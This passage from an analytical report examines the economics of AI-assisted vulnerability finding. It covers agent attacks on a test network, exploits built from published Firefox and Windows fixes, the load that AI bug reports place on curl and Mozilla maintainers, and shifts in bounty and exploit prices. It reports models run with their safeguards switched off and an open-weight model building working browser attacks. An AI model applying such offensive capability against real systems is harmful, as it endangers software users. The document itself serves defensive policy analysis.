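In the invented case from the first section, each target cost the attacker $450 in labor, and the attack needed 1,200 targets to break even. If an agent did the same work for $168, the attacker would need 181. But the test does not show that an agent could do this against real companies. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no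 cloud services and no real users.

A setup error also helped the models. The institute meant them to start with less access, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the beginning. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that they still had no passwords, but effectively started like intruders who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

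Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. They had no internet access or human help, and the institute thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Tests on real software show a similar jump between models, but with lower success rates. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

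### How fast the price falls

The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 61 percent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the cleanest comparison available because the same institute ran both models on the same network. However, it covers only two closely related models, so it can't establish a long-term rate. A percentage drop can't be calculated from earlier models because they failed to solve the range. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed at every budget the institute tried.

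*The falling cost of a hack*, from the security vendor Xint, reports a much steeper fall in the cost of finding a single bug. It describes a test of seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8 that was not in their training data. An early attempt with the best model of the time took 25 hours and cost $350 but did not find the flaw. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September one had found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

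Xint belongs to Theori, a finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge, and sells AI-powered bug-finding, so it gains from alarming figures. Its public summary omits the number of failed runs and how much of V8 each model had to search. The testers also knew the flaw existed. The $4.24 may therefore be a price with hindsight, like the $50 on OpenBSD, and a search of V8 for unknown flaws would cost far more. The tenfold drop in two months would be better evidence if Xint used the same procedure each time, but it was measured on only one bug. A slight improvement in a model may enable it to find one particular flaw while making little difference to the cost of finding the next hundred.

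Even if the fee per run keeps falling, the cost per new finding may not, because defenders will already have fixed many of the flaws that are cheap to find.

### What the prices leave out

Most of the prices above are fees for using a model. They include failed runs only when the developer reports the cost of a whole campaign, and developers may never publish the price of a failed campaign. For example, the several thousand Linux scans that produced no remote exploit would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at $20 each, but no average for successful exploits includes them.

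These figures also exclude setup. Someone has to get the program to build and run on an isolated machine, write the software that manages hundreds of agents, and collect their reports. For closed-source programs, Carlini and colleagues first used Mythos Preview to reconstruct approximate source code from the compiled program. An attacker also needs a model that will carry out the requests, and has to gain the initial access that a range like Zero Energy provides.

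Expert checking can cost more than the search. Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of a confirmed flaw as

(search cost + checking cost) / (candidate reports × share that are real)

Suppose a $20,000 search produces 60 reports of possible flaws, and 80 percent of them are real. The search costs $417 for each of the 48 real flaws. If an expert who charges $100 an hour spends four hours checking each report, that adds $24,000 and raises the cost per real flaw to $917. If only a quarter of the reports are real, the cost rises to about $2,930. If the search becomes almost free, checking will still cost $500 per real flaw, even when 80 percent of the reports are real.

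Anthropic hired outside professionals to check reports before sending them to maintainers. Across 198 reports, these experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent. Anthropic said it might eventually have to relax the rule that a person checks every report. Attackers can skip most of this work because they have no maintainer to convince.

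None of these tests measured how live defenders raise an attacker's costs. Suppose a security team stops nine out of ten attempted break-ins. At $168 per attempt, the model fees for one success rise to $1,680, which many criminals could afford. But an intruder who is caught also loses the foothold in the network and may have to buy or build another. If each attempt needs a new $5,000 foothold, one successful break-in costs $51,680, and model fees are only about 3 percent of that.

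## The cost of turning a report into an installed fix

AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, but finding a flaw makes users safer only after maintainers fix it and users install the fix. People still do much of that work by hand. Attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, so delays in installing fixes are more dangerous than they used to be.

### Five costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide a defender's costs into five parts:

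total cost = generation + validation + impact assessment + remediation packaging + triage

Generation is the search itself, including model fees and the machines that build and run the program. Validation means reproducing each report and discarding duplicates. Impact assessment determines whether an attacker could use the flaw. Remediation packaging produces a patch, tests and an explanation for reviewers. Triage here means the maintainers' subsequent work of setting priorities, reviewing the patch, shipping it and disclosing the flaw.

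Somebody has to validate every report, including the wrong ones, but the last three costs arise only for reports that prove real. As in the shorter formula in the previous section, the cost per accepted vulnerability is the total cost divided by the number of real reports, so it includes a share of the cost of the rejected reports.

### The Firefox collaboration

In early 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 Firefox source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity. That is 5.1 reports per accepted vulnerability and 8 per high-severity one.

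Checking the reports could easily have cost more than producing them. Pesoli and colleagues had no record of the hours Mozilla spent checking, so they assumed 0.5 to 2 hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour. Validation would cost $5,600 to $56,000 at those rates, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. If the search cost $5,000 to $20,000, also an assumption, it would add $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability.

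All 112 reports described real bugs, so the other 90 were not false alarms in the usual sense. Anthropic had started by validating each bug itself. While three of its researchers were checking the first one, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have no security consequences. That moved much of the validation work to Mozilla, which had staff who knew the code.

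The table extends the example to all five costs. The report counts are real, but the search cost, the hours and the $150 hourly wage are invented.

| Part | Assumed work | Total | Per accepted vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Model fees and machines | $11,000 | $500 |
| Validation | 1 hour for each of 112 reports | $16,800 | $764 |
| Impact assessment | 2 hours for each of 22 vulnerabilities | $6,600 | $300 |
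| Remediation packaging | 6 hours for each of 22 vulnerabilities | $19,800 | $900 |
| Triage | 6 hours for each of 22 vulnerabilities | $19,800 | $900 |
| All five | | $74,000 | $3,364 |

If the search became free, the cost per accepted vulnerability would fall by only 15 percent, to $2,864. If the free search also produced twice as many reports but the same 22 vulnerabilities, the cost would rise to $3,627. Pesoli and colleagues similarly argue that cheap models can raise the cost of a confirmed finding if they produce more false reports.

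### How Mozilla shipped 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing.

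*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla coped with that volume. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only had the models read code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system automates much of the validation by having a model write and run a test to trigger each suspected flaw, then dropping those it cannot reproduce.

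Mozilla built the system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Many temporary virtual machines run at once, each searching one file, and the results feed into Mozilla's existing process for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. Once this was in place, switching to a better model took little effort. But Mozilla had to adapt the process to Firefox, with constant feedback from the engineers who received the bugs, so another project could not copy it unchanged.

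Mozilla also saves time by generally not building exploits to see whether a flaw is dangerous. If a test causes a typical memory error, Mozilla assumes a determined attacker could exploit the flaw and rates it high severity. Some of the resulting fixes may be unnecessary, but engineers can use the saved time to find and fix more flaws.

Even with this machinery, over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. Few projects have that many people, and Mozilla still described long days over several months.

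New flaws are still turning up in Firefox. Version 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more and that the company had sent Mozilla suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

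It is hard to tell from these counts whether flaws are becoming scarcer, because Mozilla has changed how it reports and releases fixes. It used to group many internally found bugs under one CVE, an entry in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities. Three such entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error it finds (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). It also releases new versions more often, so fixes have less time to accumulate before each release.

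### Whether the reports are getting better

Anthropic's figures suggest that a larger share of its reports now identify serious flaws. By May 2026 reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported that they confirmed 90.6 percent as real and 62.4 percent as high or critical. That is 1.6 reports per serious flaw, compared with 8 in the Firefox collaboration. Some of the difference arises because Mozilla had asked for every crash, while these reviewers saw only findings that the model had already rated as serious.

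The share of findings that were real had reached 94.2 percent by November, but Anthropic counts a finding as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer declines to fix it. Both kinds take up a maintainer's time without leading to a new fix.

Maintainers have rated the findings as less severe than the hired reviewers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers. The model rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers know which parts of their program an outsider can reach, so their ratings are probably the better guide to what needs fixing first.

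According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects, so at most 44 percent were vulnerabilities. That is still better than in the Firefox collaboration, even though curl's maintainers had already searched their code with several AI tools. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, notes that the scanner leaves validation to the maintainers.

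### The load on maintainers

By May 22, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6 percent, according to its dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). A low share was to be expected because many of the reports were recent, but progress since then seems slow. VulnCheck found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in November, only 15 more than in early September, while total findings had grown by almost 12,000 to 37,966.

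Dividing 217 by 37,966 would greatly understate the share fixed, because most of those findings are candidate reports that maintainers have never seen. The ledger also seems to be incomplete. Garrity pointed out that in September it showed 202 fixes when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checks VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and accepts only part of it. It adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use the model on their own products, and their fixes do not appear in the ledger.

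Even the higher count of 421 is only about a sixth of the roughly 2,500 findings Anthropic had reported by September. In the simple model from the second section, more searching by both sides could help defenders only if they fixed more than half of their findings in time.

Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits how many findings it can report. Waiting for review gives other people time to find the flaws first. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

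Some maintainers have temporarily stopped doing security work. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from September 17 to October 6, after a similar break at curl. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that no emergency came up during the pause. The foundation had already published 34 CVEs that September, its highest monthly total so far. Gascón says unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software.

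Volunteer maintainers work the hours in the cost model on evenings and weekends. A plausible report may require them to relearn old code, work out what an attacker controls, test several versions and coordinate a release. Pesoli and colleagues want the organizations that run the searches to pay for validation and packaging before they report anything. In the invented example, if the finder also assessed the impact, this would cut the maintainers' share from $2,864 to $900 per vulnerability without changing the total. Pesoli and colleagues suggest judging such campaigns by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

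### From a published fix to an exploit

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 publicly known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens the time needed to exploit an N-day, a flaw that is already public but remains open on some machines. For Firefox, they gave Anthropic's models the code changes that fixed 18 flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, and the engine's versions from before and after each fix. Windows source code is secret, so the models had to compare compiled files for 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

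The table shows the results for Mythos Preview. It had three tries at each flaw, and the times are for the fastest successful one.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| First flaw triggered after | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All of these triggered within | About 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
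| Model fees for the exploits | Not stated | $15,700 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were ready within about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, including failed attempts. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

These exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits gave full control only to someone who could already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user.

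By October 2026 an open-weight model could build a complete attack on Firefox from public information. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM 5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built web pages that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and used about $1,000 of computing.

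This was possible because Firefox is open source, and Mozilla publishes a fix in the source code before releasing the version that contains it. The median gap was 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, and during that gap even careful users had no fix to install.

The $1,000 figure excludes the more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on preparation and early tests. Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, which should make the next attack harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

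Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If an exploit takes two days to build and the next weekly release closes the flaw, the attacker can use it for about five days. With a monthly release, the same exploit would work for about four weeks. If each new exploit costs $1,000, keeping a working one all year would cost about $52,000 with weekly releases and $12,000 with monthly ones. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove most of the attacker's head start on open-source programs.

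### From a released fix to an installed one

Once a fix is out, the delay depends on the people who run the software. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of enrolled devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast and say that organizations usually take many weeks or months. In the older data that Lohn and Jackson used, only about half of machines had a typical patch after 100 days.

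An 11-day rollout was good enough when most exploits took a month. If an exploit is ready on the first day, the last devices stay exposed for about ten days. A faster rollout does not help when attackers strike before the fix is available. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's finding that 884 vulnerabilities were first known to be exploited in 2025, and that attackers had exploited 29 percent of them on or before the day the CVE was published.

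Attackers still don't exploit most vulnerabilities. About 1 percent of those cataloged in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of that year. Of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by November 2026, VulnCheck knew of attacks on two. An organization can therefore reduce its risk by installing the most urgent fixes first, if it can tell which ones they are.

AI makes that harder to judge. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft's ratings reflect what human attackers find worthwhile, and may need to change.

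Some devices get fixes very late or never. Industrial control systems may have to keep running between scheduled maintenance dates, and medical and household devices often depend on their manufacturer for new software. An exploit can keep working on these devices for years after a fix is released.

In the invented case from the first section, an attacker who studied a published fix needed 400 targets to recover the cost of a $20,000 exploit. If the exploit costs $2,000, the attacker needs only 40. The attack is then profitable unless more than 960 of the 1,000 companies install the fix in time, up from more than 600.

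### Patches written by AI

AI can also write the fix, but people still have to review it. In Team Atlanta's test, about a fifth of the best agent's patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. If an expert paid $150 an hour spent an hour on each patch that passed, review would add about $188 to the cost of each correct patch.

Anthropic gives its patching agents tools to check whether the original input still triggers the flaw and whether the program still passes its tests. The agents can run these checks repeatedly and correct their own work. Faulty patches got past similar checks in Team Atlanta's test. Anthropic describes such checks as a minimum requirement and advises maintainers to review AI patches as strictly as patches from any other outside contributor.

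A patch can save maintainers work even if they rewrite it, because it shows where the finder thinks the fault is. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that its reports were easier to trust when they included a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a proposed patch.

Pesoli and colleagues recommend sending reviewers a fuller package that also explains which assumption in the old code was wrong, what the patch changes, and what might stop working for other programs. A single security fix is easy enough to review without this, but a hundred at once may change more of the program than its maintainers can keep track of.

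Whether AI is easing the review bottleneck depends on who is reviewing. Mozilla shipped nearly 20 times its usual number of fixes in a month, so a large paid team with good automation can increase its output quickly, at least for a while. The pauses at curl and OpenJS suggest that volunteers are much less able to do this. The published accounts don't give the hours people spent on each patch, so they don't show whether AI-written patches are getting quicker to review.

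### Removing whole classes of bugs

A project can avoid much of this work if it makes a whole type of bug impossible or harmless. Mozilla did this for prototype pollution. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behavior from shared templates called prototypes, so an attacker who alters a template can affect every object based on it. Researchers had repeatedly used this trick to escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla froze the templates by default instead of fixing each case. It later found many failed attempts by AI models to use this route in its logs.

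Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Google reported in 2024 that such errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most old code alone. This worked because new code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws. The approach may work less well now that AI can search old code cheaply, and it doesn't prevent logic errors.

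Isolation limits the damage bugs do without removing them. Because of Firefox's sandbox, an attacker usually needs at least two flaws instead of one. But isolation systems are also software and can have bugs of their own. In 2026, Mozilla fixed a gap in RLBox, a system that isolates third-party library code within the browser.

Xiao and colleagues also recommend protections that block a common method of attack. A hardware shadow stack, for example, keeps a protected copy of the addresses a program should return to after each function. If an attacker has changed the ordinary copy, the processor stops the program. The bug remains, but the attacker needs another way to use it.

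Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee and has been the most expensive. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published a machine-checked proof that its about 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on new tools. At a hypothetical $200,000 per person-year, that is $4 million, or about $460 per line. At that rate, a million lines would cost $460 million. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it cannot show that the specification forbids everything an attacker might want to do.

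The costs in the Firefox example give a rough test of when such a rewrite pays for itself. At $3,364 per vulnerability, a $1 million rewrite would have to prevent about 300 vulnerabilities. A project like Firefox, which fixed 423 in one month, might reach that number quickly, while a small library might never reach it. This calculation counts only the costs of finding and fixing flaws. Preventing a flaw also spares users an urgent update and leaves attackers without a fix to study.

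Pesoli and colleagues see this kind of systematic cleanup as one of the best uses of AI for defenders. One pass over the code can reveal hundreds of outdated functions or missing checks. The maintainers already have the tests and the authority to make the fixes, though they would still have to review every change.

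## Bug bounties and the prices of exploits

If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, the prices people pay for them should change. Software owners pay bug bounties to learn of flaws they can fix, while brokers and governments buy working exploits to keep secret and use. Bounties have changed partly as theory predicts. The curl project now pays nothing for reports and still gets more than it can comfortably handle, while some large companies have raised their payments for well-documented ones. The public exploit prices date from 2024, which is too early to show how AI has affected that market.

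### What each buyer pays for

A bounty hunter has to demonstrate a flaw well enough for the owner's engineers to reproduce and fix it, whereas a broker's customer wants dependable access to somebody else's device. According to Pesoli and colleagues, an exploit sells for more if it works remotely without any action by the victim, escapes the sandbox, runs on the versions people use, seldom fails and is hard to detect. Meeting all these conditions often requires chaining several flaws.

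In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, up to $5 million for Android, up to $3.5 million for the Safari browser and up to $3 million for Chrome. It offered $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage. The offers were for exclusive use of a working exploit. A researcher who reports the same flaw to the software's owner gets a much smaller reward, and the fix makes the exploit useless on every updated device.

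### Why a price is not a production cost

Pesoli and colleagues use a model in which an exploit's price depends on how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and what alternatives exist. Production cost affects how many exploits come to market but doesn't set the price by itself.

Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to develop, and an intelligence agency values the access it provides at $2 million. A lone seller could charge close to $2 million. If five sellers offer equally good exploits, competition may push the price down toward $50,000, even though the development cost hasn't changed.

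Substitutes such as stolen passwords also limit what attackers will pay for exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 data breach report, in which intruders got in through a vulnerability in 20 percent of cases, stolen or misused credentials in 22 percent and phishing in 16 percent. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of break-ins, put vulnerabilities at 33 percent and stolen credentials at 16 percent.

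Pesoli and colleagues predict that the market will split as flaws become cheaper to find. Common flaws that any AI tool can find should fall in price, because supply grows and owners can run the tools themselves. Reliable exploit chains should stay expensive, because finding one more flaw is only a small part of building them. They also expect owners to spend more in total on judging reports and to pay a premium for reports that save them this work.

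### Bounties before AI

Two studies of human bounty hunters give a baseline. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations. The rate of rewarded finds fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since a program's launch. At that rate, the tenth week would yield about 40 percent as many finds as the first. Lohn and Jackson used about the same exponent for their bounty crowd.

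An individual hunter's expected payoff also fell with each additional find in the same program. The chance of reaching a kth find fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward for k finds grew as k^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it fell as k^−0.45 and at the tenth find was about 35 percent of what it was at the first. Across all programs together, the expected payoff rose slightly with each find. Hunters therefore did better by moving between programs, and they did move. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing program.

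New hunters mattered more to a program than extra effort from existing ones. The number of bugs grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the variety of skills that newcomers bring. But this is only a correlation, and software with many easy bugs may attract more hunters.

Earlier research, including a 2013 study by Finifter and colleagues, measured how productive hunters were but provided little evidence about the effect of higher rewards. Google made a better test possible in July 2024 by raising the top reward in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010 while leaving rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who did the research at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with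 the six months from July. Their data cover 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers and stop at the end of 2024, before AI tools became common.

The elasticity in the table is the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in the average payment. The last column is the extra monthly spending divided by the extra monthly finds. The two categories overlap.

| Type of find | Finds per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity | Extra spending per extra find |
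|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 | $17,100 |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 | $16,800 |

Google paid an average of $7,558 for a severe flaw after it raised its rewards, but each additional flaw cost more than twice that because Google also paid the higher rate for flaws that people would have reported anyway. This cost estimate assumes that the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports, which the data don't establish for severe flaws. The evidence is better for flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, where reports rose by about 2.3 a month when the rewards increased. Two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same showed no significant change.

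The higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive hunters and led experienced ones to look for more valuable flaws, but they did not bring in more new hunters each month. Wang and colleagues suggest that people were already finding most of the easy flaws they could, so paying more for these would have achieved little. AI has since made such flaws much easier to find.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

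According to The Stack, curl's bug bounty program had paid a little over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. In 2025 it began to receive many false reports written with language models. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gave an example in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report named a nonexistent function and included a made-up record of a crash.

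A reward can make such reports profitable even if almost all of them are wrong. Suppose a bounty pays $500, an AI-written report costs $2 to produce and 1 in 50 is real. The sender earns an average of $10 per report, for a profit of $8. If checking each report costs the project $100, it spends $5,000 on checking for every real flaw. A $10 entry fee, refunded for real reports, would turn the sender's profit into an average loss of $1.80 per report. A careful researcher whose reports are right half the time would still make an average of $243 per report.

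Stenberg's curl project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Later that month, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the inflow of reports had dropped substantially, though the change of platform may have contributed. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. By mid-March, no reporter had asked about the missing money, according to one of Stenberg's weekly letters.

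Then the reports came back, and most of them described real problems. Volume soon doubled, and about 15 to 16 percent of reports were vulnerabilities, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*. In May, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* put the rate at more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. For a stretch in October, curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's letter of October 24, 2026. The project had received hundreds of reports over the preceding few months, and Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says that all of them involved AI.

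After curl stopped paying bounties, it received more vulnerability reports. The bounty had originally paid people for the time they spent searching. Once AI did most of the searching, other motives, such as reputation or publicity for a security product, were apparently enough. The startup AISLE alone accounts for 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person (Stenberg 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*).

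Ending the bounty may also have reduced the number of false reports, but better models arrived in the same weeks. HackerOne, where many programs still pay bounties, says the quality of reports on its platform is improving too, so better models probably explain much of the change at curl.

Accurate reports can still be of little use. In November, Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

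| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The confirmed share of 11 percent is far below the 44 percent that VulnCheck's partial count allowed for. It is also below curl's average for the year, partly because the project has become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. The scanner was good at finding bugs but rated them as far more serious for security than they were. One report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw that the report described.

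The curl project cannot simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to issue a CVE for a real one, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue it. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. More than 90 percent of reports in recent years have been below high severity, so the rule covers most reports.

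Curl's newer problem is a shortage of people to handle decent reports. An entry fee would not have solved this, because fees mainly deter bad reports. With a $500 bounty and the $10 fee, a sender whose reports are right 15 percent of the time would still make about $65 per report on average. In May, Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he did not expect much to change.

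### Programs that still pay

HackerOne's experience is similar on a larger scale. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of the AI-driven flood of reports to February. In the third quarter of 2026, the platform received 130 percent more reports than a year earlier, a record. Lee, the company's head of operations, says the share of useful reports is improving but gives no figure.

Payouts have risen more slowly. Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, wrote in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that researchers earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, up more than 25 percent. If reports roughly doubled over the same period, the average payout per report fell by more than a third. Such a drop could reflect lower rewards, more duplicates or a smaller share of valid reports, but the published totals don't separate these.

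HackerOne's CEO, Sprague, says in an interview that easy findings now pay less, but argues that hunters can still earn well from flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse (*What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Zorz, 2026). In HackerOne's own survey, 68 percent of researchers said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. HackerOne sells bounty programs, so it has an interest in showing that human hunters are still worth paying. An AI tool from the company XBOW had already reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

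Smaller programs have struggled with the volume of reports. The software firm Superthread closed its program and Winston AI temporarily closed its public bounty, according to Splunk. The software company Elastic, which used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close without a fix.

HackerOne has kept up better by automating part of the checking. Its AI agents now process nearly half of all reports, mainly obvious spam, duplicates and reports of harmless behavior. In October it completed the first review of about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier. The cost of judging an easy report on the platform has therefore probably fallen, even as the total work has grown. At curl, judging one issue can take hours or days, and Stenberg says better reports take longer because the maintainers cannot dismiss them quickly.

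Hunters now also have to verify their identity before submitting to HackerOne's paid programs, and reports from hunters with a good record are reviewed first. Both rules discourage spam, but they may also slow newcomers. Programs could miss bugs as a result, because newcomers found many of the additional bugs in both studies of human hunters.

Companies that set their own rewards have mostly raised them. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 percent more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Some of that rise probably came from a reward increase in July 2024, which applied to only half of that year. In 2026 Google also changed its Android and Chrome rewards and bonuses to favor the kinds of flaws and reports it now finds most useful. Pesoli and colleagues see this as a sign that owners now pay for depth and evidence more than for the number of reports.

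OpenAI raised its top bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 it kept $100,000 as the maximum basic reward but added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). One bonus is for high-quality reports, and OpenAI says a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps its engineers fix it. This fits the prediction that owners will pay more for reports that save them work.

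Cheaper discovery has not lowered bounties everywhere. The rest of OpenAI's change raised rewards, even for medium-severity flaws. The middle of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI already uses its own models to search for flaws, and it may be paying more because the remaining ones are harder to find. It may also have been paying too little before.

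### Have exploit chains kept their price?

Crowdfense's price list dates from 2024, before AI models could build browser exploits, so it cannot show whether prices for those exploits have fallen since. A proper test would compare it with a later list from the same broker for the same products. Even that comparison would cover only the broker's offers, because actual sale prices usually stay secret.

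Before AI, exploit prices rose as products became more secure. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the industry who said exploits had become more complicated and took longer to develop. By that logic, prices should fall first for the products that AI can now attack cheaply.

Production costs suggest that this may differ between products. The $1,000 attacks on Firefox by Ament and colleagues relied on fixes that were already public, so they were not the long-lasting, secret exploits that brokers buy. The team's failure on Chrome fits the prediction that the best exploit chains are still scarce, though it was only one attempt.

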